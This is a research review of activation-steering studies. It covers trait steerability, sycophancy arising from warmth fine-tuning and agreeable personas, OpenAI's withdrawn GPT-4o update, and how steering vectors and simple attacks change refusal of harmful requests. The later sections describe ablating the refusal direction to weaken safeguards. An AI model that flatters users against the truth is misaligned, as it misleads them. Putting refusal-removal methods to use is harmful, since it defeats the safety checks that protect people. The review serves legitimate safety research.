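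The low score for public figures is the most reliable result, because they also did worst when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength. The high score for personality traits, 90.8, is harder to interpret. Bas and Novak compared steering only with prompting, not with the unaltered model. Models are usually agreeable and conscientious already, so part of the score may reflect their default behavior. In the tests of different strengths, stock characters peaked higher than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table. Steering also roughly halved the answers' coherence, which would hurt a detailed impersonation more than a general mood.

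Inventing facts stood out here too, with steering raising its score more than 60 points above what prompting achieved. A model told to make things up may comply only partly, so prompting would be a poor way to measure how far this trait can be pushed.

The studies disagree about formatting. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues steered three small models towards 150 concepts and counted a success only if the answer showed the concept and still addressed the question. Steering with difference-of-means vectors succeeded 9–12% of the time for formatting, such as writing in capitals, and 20–30% for personas, topics and habits of conversation, such as asking a clarifying question. These rates are low partly because they average over every strength tried, including many that were too weak or too strong.

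By contrast, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) found that bullet points and capitals for emphasis were among the easiest of 36 writing styles to steer, after tuning the layer and strength for each style in two models. The hardest included rhyme and screenplay form. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect a whole answer evenly and that models already use often. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, while a vector pushes equally on every word. This explanation seems better than simply dividing traits into shallow formatting and deep character. If it is right, traits such as hyperbole, which can appear in any sentence, should also be easier to steer.

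### Pushing two traits at once

Zeng and colleagues also tested all 171 pairs of the 19 generic traits in Qwen, adding both vectors at layer 20 and maximum strength. They called a pair constructive if both traits stayed high, dominant if one stayed high and the other was suppressed, and destructive if both fell below the levels they reached alone. The last column is the sum of the two trait scores, so its maximum is 200.

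| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | |

Every destructive pair combined two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues explain this by describing natural traits as anchors. A natural trait scores high without steering and tends to stay high when the model is steered, so a pair that includes one keeps at least one high score. A steerable trait scores high only because of its vector, so when two such vectors interfere, nothing else keeps either score high.

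The explanation is plausible, though it partly restates the definition of a natural trait. None of the 51 pairs with a natural trait were destructive, whereas about 12 would have been if destructive outcomes were spread evenly. But all 51 pairs include at least one of the same three natural traits, one of which is probably talkativeness. It is not surprising that a model stays talkative while its anger and sarcasm cancel out.

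The destructive pairs, which collapsed, were if anything more alike than the other pairs, although similar traits might be expected to reinforce each other. The audit measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The average was 0.24 for destructive pairs, 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. The destructive pairs included evil with sarcasm and evil with anger.

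*ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a different way of combining traits, points out that adding vectors can cancel opposed ones and over-amplify similar ones. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.24 makes the sum about 1.6 times as long as either one. Zeng and colleagues were already using their maximum strength, so many pairs may have collapsed because the total push was too large. This can't be the full explanation, since unrelated vectors also add up to 1.4 times the length of one.

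Weaker pushes also interfere with each other. After tuning each vector so that the text stayed coherent, Subbiah and colleagues combined pairs of styles in five ways. On average, a style scored between 16 and 40 points lower in a pair than alone. *PERSONA* had more success with broad personality traits. Adding the vectors for outgoing and compassionate produced high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. But compassion was already near its ceiling in that model, so we would expect this pair to combine well if natural traits are anchors.

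### A map or a set of controls?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for describing a model's dispositions than for setting them. There is good evidence that they are unreliable for setting them. When Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on general questions and then used them for summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker and one, writing like a tweet, became stronger.

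In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and found directions that predicted the characters' scores. The directions also cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait. Steering the model with one of these directions changed which statements about extraversion it chose, but had little visible effect on its open-ended answers. Describing an extraverted character in the prompt completely overrode the steering. But they added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, which is a weaker intervention than adding it throughout the answer.

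Steering vectors do control traits in some settings. On a benchmark of personality expression, *PERSONA* scored 9.60, against 9.61 for fine-tuning, and most traits rose roughly in line with steering strength between −1 and 2. Lu and colleagues kept activations within a fixed range along the Assistant Axis, which stabilised models that would otherwise have drifted from their default character. Both cases involve moderate changes to broad dispositions, which is less ambitious than pushing any trait to any level.

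Zeng and colleagues mapped the traits by pushing them with vectors, so a trait's place on the map changes if its vector affects emails differently than general questions. Much of the map can also be drawn without vectors. Because the full test takes many hours per trait, Zeng and colleagues propose a quicker screen that uses only the unaltered model. It scores the model's answers to 20–40 questions and predicts that a trait is "natural" if the score is 70 or above, "intractable" if the model refuses to write examples of the trait, and "steerable" otherwise.

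The screen matched the full test for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. It would have made the full test unnecessary for 40% of traits in Qwen and 56% in gpt-oss, and it mislabelled a steerable trait as natural only once (optimism in gpt-oss, which barely met the cutoff for steerable). The screen is therefore useful, but its agreement with the full test also means that the three labels mostly reflect how the model behaves without steering. The vectors add information about the size of each gain and how pairs behave, and they recovered a trait that the model had refused to show.

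The activations used to build a vector may also help predict whether it will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how well the two sets of examples separate:

separation = (distance between the two averages)² / (variance within one set + variance within the other)

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how steeply a model's preference for the trait rose with steering strength. Bas and Novak had found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between separation and steering success, but they measured the raw gap between the two sets, which ignores how scattered each set is. They also scored free text, while Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions. The ratio is therefore promising for choosing vectors, but nobody has shown that it predicts how a model will write.

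Which traits can be pushed also depends on the character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits while prompts gave the model different personas, and the vectors differed between personas. The direction for assertiveness, for example, changed with the persona. A trait that resists a push in the default assistant might therefore move easily once a user has asked the model to play someone else.

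## Does a warmer or more agreeable model become less honest?

Training a model to sound warmer makes it less accurate and more likely to agree with users who are wrong. It is harder to establish whether the model also becomes less honest, because most studies measure accuracy or agreement instead. An answer is accurate if it is true, agreeable if it matches what the user said, and honest if it matches what the model would otherwise treat as true. Agreement is harmless when the user is right, and a model that never learned the capital of Mongolia can get it wrong without being dishonest. A model comes much closer to dishonesty if it says the capital of France is Paris when asked neutrally, but London when the user suggests London.

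### Training a model to be warm

The strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 replies. They sampled equally from factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and a miscellaneous group. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, while instructing it to keep the meaning and factual accuracy the same. They checked this by comparing 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

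They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the new replies. To measure warmth, they used a small language model to calculate how much more probable a text is after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". The scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

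The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual questions. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to the original error rates. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.)

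Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user, a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London"), or both to each question. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | about 7 |
| Question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
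| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of their examples, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and adds "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

Only about 4 of the 11 extra points in the wrong-belief row come from the wrong belief. The other 7 also appear when the user has expressed no belief for the model to agree with. Warmth training therefore reduced accuracy in general and also increased sycophancy. A user's sadness widened the gap by about as much as a wrong belief did.

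The sycophantic errors are also better evidence of dishonesty. The models answered every question both with and without the wrong belief, so an answer that is wrong only when the belief is included is unlikely to come from ignorance. The errors on plain questions are more ambiguous. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that they kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. (The smallest, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.) But those tests use different questions, so they can't show whether a warm model had the knowledge to answer a particular question it got wrong.

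To test whether any fine-tuning would have done this damage, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were always lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the study's July 2025 preprint, had reported a similar result with cold versions of Qwen and Llama only.

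The comparison rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause, but cold replies are also more direct and concise than warm ones, and either difference could improve accuracy. Reply length explains little of the rise in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, and adjusting for this only reduced the average rise from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

A more serious concern is that GPT-4o may have softened some corrections while rewriting replies to be warmer. The models would then have learned to soften corrections directly from their training data. The link between warmth and lower honesty would be real, but it would come from how GPT-4o writes warm replies and not necessarily from the models trained on them. A check of 50 of the 3,667 replies could easily miss this.

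Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment without rewritten replies, which partly answers this objection. They put the same warmth instructions into the system prompts of Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. Accuracy fell again, though by less and not in every case. The largest drops, 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama, came when the user stated a wrong belief. The trade-off therefore doesn't depend entirely on the rewritten data. It may also be avoidable, and the researchers suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

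### Giving the model an agreeable persona

A warmth instruction changes how the default assistant talks, while a persona prompt replaces the assistant with another character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 personas, ranging from a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling firms to a monk who prays all day for people who are suffering. Each model first rated every persona on a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire, with half the items reverse-scored.

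Each model then played each persona and responded to 4,950 opinions phrased to invite agreement, for example that schools should abolish grades. Each response scored 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for partly agreeing or partly disagreeing, and 0 for disagreeing. In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often, and in Llama 3.1 8B the correlation between a persona's agreeableness and its agreement with the user was 0.87. But in those nine models, the average persona agreed less than the model did without a persona.

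The table divides the personas into a less agreeable half and a more agreeable half. The first three models are among the nine, and the last two are exceptions.

| Model | No persona | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

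Both findings can hold because a correlation compares personas only with each other. Subtracting the same amount from every persona's score would leave the correlation unchanged. In Llama, taking on a persona lowered agreement by about 0.3 on average, while the more agreeable half of the personas scored only 0.08 higher than the less agreeable half. Across the nine models, the difference between the halves ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, and even the more agreeable half always scored below the model with no persona.

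Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit persona anchors the model's behaviour. A simpler possibility is that a character with a job and a history has its own views, and so more reason to disagree than a default assistant. Either way, a persona that is just as detailed but only moderately agreeable would be a better baseline than the unprompted model for measuring the effect of agreeableness.

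The study measures agreement and provides little evidence about accuracy or honesty, because the opinions have no correct answers. It may not isolate sycophancy either, since a model playing a monk is probably just staying in character when it agrees that greed is harmful. A stricter test would also give the monk the opposite opinion, since only a sycophant would agree with both.

The relationship also varies between models. The smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything regardless of its persona. The correlation was negative in Gemma 3 1B, Yi 6B and gpt-oss-20b, most strongly in gpt-oss-20b, at −0.48. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because the smallest and largest models were both exceptions.

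### Sycophancy among other directions

Researchers can also use activations to study which traits go with sycophancy. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) proposes that sycophancy is a mixture of more basic traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. One proposed mixture is flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness, which would produce someone who feels what others feel, adapts to them and doesn't ask questions. All five mixtures include some aspect of agreeableness.

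Jain and colleagues' preliminary results don't fit this well. In models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, they built a vector for sycophancy and one for each HEXACO trait, using 200 contrasting pairs of examples for each vector. The sycophancy vector was most similar to the extraversion vector. It also resembled the honesty-humility vector, which is odd because people who score low on that trait flatter others to get what they want. The researchers suggest that modesty may explain this resemblance.

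The sycophancy and extraversion vectors may be similar because they share a style. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots' behaviour. Their ratings of sycophancy divided into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. If the sycophantic examples used to build a vector also sound more excited, the vector will probably resemble extraversion whether or not extraverted models agree with false claims. Jain and colleagues had not yet steered any model with these vectors, so their cosines don't show whether one trait causes the other.

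Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) did steer models in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, and found that vectors with low similarity can have similar effects. They compared vectors for three critical roles (skeptic, judge and devil's advocate) with a targeted vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The role vectors came from the Assistant Axis study by Lu and colleagues, who had not built them with sycophancy in mind.

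The test had 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. Kelkar and colleagues measured the log of the ratio of the matching answer's probability to the other answer's. In Gemma 2 27B, the skeptic vector lowered this by 0.71, which roughly halves the ratio, and the targeted vector lowered it by 0.88. On average, the three role vectors had 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Yet at the layer where the steering took place, the cosine between each role vector and the targeted vector was between −0.17 and 0.17, so they were nearly unrelated. A low cosine between two trait vectors is therefore weak evidence that the traits are independent.

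The figure for Qwen is less impressive than it looks, because some of the reduction may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Random vectors of the same length achieved about 40% of the roles' average effect in Qwen, compared with about 25% in Gemma, and their effects in Qwen varied widely. Qwen's choices also changed less evenly than its probabilities. It originally chose the matching answer 84% of the time. The targeted vector lowered this by 21 percentage points, the skeptic role by 18, and the judge role by only 4.

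A role's name is also an unreliable guide to its effect on sycophancy. Steering towards a peacekeeper, pacifist or collaborator didn't reliably make Gemma more sycophantic. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy in both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards the role and Qwen away from it.

Less agreement isn't always an improvement. When researchers suppressed positive emotions inside Claude, it became less sycophantic but harsher. A skeptical model might also reject true claims. Kelkar and colleagues checked this in Qwen with eight true and eight false claims. With the skeptic or judge vector, Qwen gave the correct fact for all 16, just as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, three answers were unclear. This is encouraging, but 16 easy claims (one was that water is an element) can't show that accuracy is intact. The philosophical questions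 measure only agreement, so neither test shows whether the skeptic vector makes a model more honest.

### Is sycophancy one trait?

These studies, like others, use "sycophancy" for endorsing a false fact, agreeing with an opinion and picking a philosophical position. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found behaviours that differ in whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and in whether they are explicit or implicit. Forty-four papers covered explicit agreement with a factual error, but only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering standards. In a survey of 106 experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count.

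Different definitions of sycophancy can produce opposite results. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in when users dispute facts, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. A model can even be sycophantic by disagreeing. Cheng (2025) gives the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong". If the model replies that the user did nothing wrong, it contradicts the user's stated belief but protects the user's self-image.

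Steering experiments can test whether these behaviours share a mechanism. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three of them. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine agreement is repeating a true one, such as 18 − 12 = 6. Sycophantic praise is praise such as "You are brilliant", whatever the answer. The researchers used only questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so sycophantic agreement here is inaccurate and close to dishonest.

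In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. This suggests that the model first represents agreement in general and later distinguishes the two kinds, even though the resulting words can look the same.

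Vennemeyer and colleagues then pushed each behaviour and measured the other two. The table gives the average size of the change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour pushed | Change in that behaviour | Larger change in the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
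| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The cross-effects are small, although in Llama pushing praise changed one of the kinds of agreement about a fifth as much as it changed praise. But the design would have hidden a coupling between the two kinds of agreement, because the unsteered models already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Genuine agreement could hardly rise when the experimenters pushed sycophantic agreement up, and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall when they pushed genuine agreement down.

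A harder test in Qwen3-30B avoids most of this problem. It used common misconceptions, such as the claim that there is a secret military base under Denver Airport, and the unsteered model agreed with the user's misinformation in about half of its answers. Pushing sycophantic agreement still changed sycophantic agreement about 4.5 times as much as it changed genuine agreement. Pushing genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as it changed sycophantic agreement. The two behaviors are therefore separable, but less cleanly than they appeared to be on the arithmetic questions.

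When Vennemeyer and colleagues pushed a model towards agreement, praise barely rose, although nothing prevented it from rising. This is better evidence that agreement and praise are separate. A developer who trains a model not to endorse false claims shouldn't assume that it will also stop flattering people. The same evidence helps explain why a general sycophancy vector still works. A vector built from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for several behaviours, so it can move them all at once even if they are separate.

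Agreement itself may divide further. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In each conversation, a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and the assistant corrected the claim or stayed neutral. The user then pushed back, and the model being tested wrote the next reply. (Another model had written the assistant's first reply, so the tested model was abandoning a position it had been given.)

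They trained a simple classifier to detect one kind of sycophantic reply from the model's activations, then tested it on the other kind. They also built a steering vector for each kind. In the first two rows of the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
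| Classifier trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, either vector steered both kinds of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama, the opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual vector by only 19. The factual vector could change the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector by 11. Using the two vectors separately in Llama also reduced sycophancy further than using a single combined vector. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy was 7% with separate vectors and 14% with the combined one.

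So whether sycophancy is one trait seems to depend on the model. Two models are too few to say why, and Baez and colleagues warn that small differences between their sets of examples may have affected the results.

In tests by Shah and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest link between agreeable personas and agreement with opinions. But the model seems to represent factual and opinion sycophancy separately, so that link is weak evidence that an agreeable persona would make it endorse false claims. Ibrahim and colleagues tested facts directly, so their result for this model doesn't depend on a connection between the two kinds of sycophancy.

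### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows a similar change in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

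The problem came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write high-scoring ones. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

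An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes part of the problem to the model's intended personality, explaining that desirable qualities such as trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. The episode therefore looks like a supportive character pushed too far, which fits the results of warmth training. But it is much weaker evidence that warmth makes a model less honest, because OpenAI changed several things at once and was not trying to increase warmth alone. The ratings could have rewarded agreement directly, without first making the model warmer. OpenAI also published no measurements of accuracy or honesty before and after the update.

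The episode is more informative about testing. Offline evaluations and user trials had missed the problem, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users in the trials seemed to like it. It has since said it will add one and treat personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. The warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues might have passed similar checks, since most did as well as the originals on standard tests, and the increase in errors was largest when users were sad or mistaken.

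## Does changing another trait alter what a model refuses?

Steering a model towards a trait with no obvious link to safety can change how often it helps with harmful requests. The change ranges from under one percentage point to more than 50, depending on the trait, the model and whether the user is trying to get around its refusals. Much of the research explains these changes by comparing the trait's steering vector with the refusal direction.

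### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in 2024. It is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Taking the activations at the last token of each request gives one candidate direction per layer. Li and colleagues built their candidates from 128 requests of each kind and chose between them using 32 more of each. They considered only candidates that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and barely changed its answers to harmless requests when ablated. From these, they picked the one whose ablation left the model refusing the fewest harmful requests.

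An experimenter may be able to control a behaviour by changing a direction that the model does not normally rely on for that behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by disabling the 3,000 connections that contributed most to the refusal direction. The log-odds of refusing a harmful request, which are positive when refusal is more likely than not, fell from 4.9 to −9.7. They then restored only the projection on the refusal direction at layer 15, which is one number per token, and the log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. Disabling random connections instead had little effect.

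One direction seems to capture much more of refusal than of sycophancy, at least in this model. The researchers told the model to be sycophantic, then gave it the projection onto the sycophancy direction that it would have had if told not to be. Its behaviour changed by less than a third of the difference that the two instructions produce. The comparison somewhat favours refusal, because the researchers had chosen the disabled connections for their contribution to the refusal direction.

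### Measuring many behaviours at once

The widest survey of these cross-effects is *SteeringSafety*, the benchmark by Siu and colleagues. It covers nine "safety perspectives" with 18 datasets. Five of these are refusal, implicit bias, explicit bias, and two kinds of hallucination: contradicting a supplied text and inventing unsupported facts. The other four are:

- social behaviours, which include sycophancy, promoting particular brands, claiming human qualities and trying to keep the user talking
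- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and quietly altering a user's opinion while rewording it
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

Siu and colleagues used five steering methods to remove refusal, reduce each kind of bias and reduce each kind of hallucination. They did this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured how everything else changed. They summarise the cross-effects as

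entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)²]

where n is the number of datasets outside the target perspective. Suppose there are three such datasets, and their scores change by 0, 0.1 and −0.2. The squares are 0, 0.01 and 0.04, their average is about 0.017, and the square root is about 0.13. A plain average would be only −0.03, because the gain would cancel half of the loss.

Squaring also hides whether a change was good or bad, so Siu and colleagues divided the squared total into harmful and beneficial parts. In the example, the loss accounts for 0.04 of the 0.05 total, or 80%. The table gives the entanglement they measured, in percentage points.

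| Behaviour measured | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Normative judgement (morality only) | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reducing hallucination or bias changed refusal by less than one point. Removing refusal changed social behaviours by almost 13 points, nearly all of it for the worse. This may be partly because refusing and behaving well socially overlap. A model that answers a request for friendship by explaining that it is only an AI is partly declining the request, so a model that can't decline will do worse. Siu and colleagues advise treating the social scores as rough trends, because they come from an LLM judge whose ratings match people's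 less closely on these behaviours.

The small changes in refusal are weak evidence that refusal is independent of the other traits. The models refused more than 95% of the harmful requests before steering, and the requests contained no attempt to get around refusal, so a modest weakening might not have shown. Steering also often had little effect on the trait it targeted. Bias steering closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, and some kinds of hallucination barely changed. The main experiments filtered out disruptive interventions. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled when steering targeted refusal or hallucination.

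Of the 990 individual changes from steering, 515 (52%) were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, so they made up 84% of the squared total.

Political views are missing from the table because neither direction counts as an improvement. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right, and the shifts ranged from 28% left to 25% right. These shifts may be weak evidence of how the models would discuss politics. In the main experiments, Llama answered outside the permitted choices 67% of the time and Gemma 35%, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted choices instead.

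The effects on other traits also depended on the steering method. When Llama was steered on inventing facts, one method also reduced how often it contradicted a supplied text, while another method increased it. An effect on another trait found with one method may therefore come from that method's vector rather than from a connection between the traits.

### Steering only when it is needed

Siu and colleagues also tried conditional, or gated, steering, which Lee and colleagues had proposed in 2024. This method uses a second vector that represents the kind of prompt the intervention is meant for. The system calculates the cosine between the model's activations on each prompt and this vector, and steers only if the cosine passes a threshold.

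This removed refusal as effectively as unfiltered steering did, with side effects close to those of the filtered version. It worked badly for bias because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the gate often opened at the wrong time.

Gating limits when an intervention acts, but changing one trait can still affect others. Under gated steering meant to stop it from contradicting a supplied text, Llama complied with some harmful requests, became much more biased and did worse on moral questions. A developer might reasonably use a gate in a product, but in a stress test it could hide the effects on other traits the experimenter is looking for.

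### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues looked for a way to predict which vectors change refusal. They built vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and a wish to survive, in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They steered each model at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave it 100 harmful requests, both alone and reworded by two simple, published attacks to make the model less likely to refuse.

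Steering usually changed harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests a model helps with, by less than 15 percentage points when the requests were sent alone. When an attack was added, the change often exceeded 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 and a fall of 50.

The name of a trait was a poor guide to its effect on harmful compliance. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally increased compliance, as one might expect, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights or towards coordination with other AIs reduced it.

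The cosine between each vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how much harmful compliance changed per unit of strength:

safety change = (compliance at 1.5 − compliance at −1.5) / 3

They then fitted a straight line for each model:

safety change = γ₀ + γ₁ × cosine with the refusal direction + error

In Qwen 7B under the first attack, γ₁ was −125. The line therefore predicts that if one vector's cosine is 0.1 higher than another's, its effect on harmful compliance will be 12.5 points lower per unit of strength. The next table gives R², the share of the variation between vectors that the cosine explains.

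| Model | Requests alone | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Under the first attack, which Li and colleagues treat as their main test, R² was at least 0.85 in five models but only 0.02 in the smallest. Steering changed the smallest model's compliance under this attack by only 1.4 points on average, compared with 20.6 points for Qwen 14B, so there was hardly any variation to explain. Size is probably not the reason for the low R², since the same small model had values of 0.66 and 0.88 in the other two tests.

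Each line is based on only nine vectors, so one or two extreme vectors could shift it substantially. But the relationship appeared in nearly every test, and it also held for harmless requests. A vector that pointed away from the refusal direction made Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests, and one that pointed towards it made them refuse many more. This suggests that the vectors change a model's general readiness to refuse, not just its judgement of what is harmful.

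General damage to the models seems an unlikely explanation, because in almost every test fewer than 5% of answers were unintelligible. The knowledge scores are weaker evidence against damage than Li and colleagues suggest. Steering changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 8.5 points in Llama and 12.3 in Qwen 7B. Gemma scored 22% without steering, which is worse than guessing, so damage could not lower its score much. *Steering at the Source* found that MMLU can miss a collapse in the quality of a model's writing.

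Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because γ₁ was steeper in larger Qwen models. But they did not rescale the vectors to a common length, and activations can be larger in larger models, so a strength of 1 may have pushed Qwen 32B harder than Qwen 7B.

### Taking the overlap away

Li and colleagues tested whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the change in safety by removing that direction from each steering vector before adding the vector to the model. The average change in harmful compliance shrank by 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. Most of the change remained, so the overlap causes only part of it.

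This is surprising given how well the cosine predicted the change. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector that no longer overlaps with this one could still overlap with others. Later layers may also recreate the removed component. If vectors that oppose the known refusal direction tend to oppose the others too, the cosine would be a good predictor even though the known direction accounts for only a small part of the effect.

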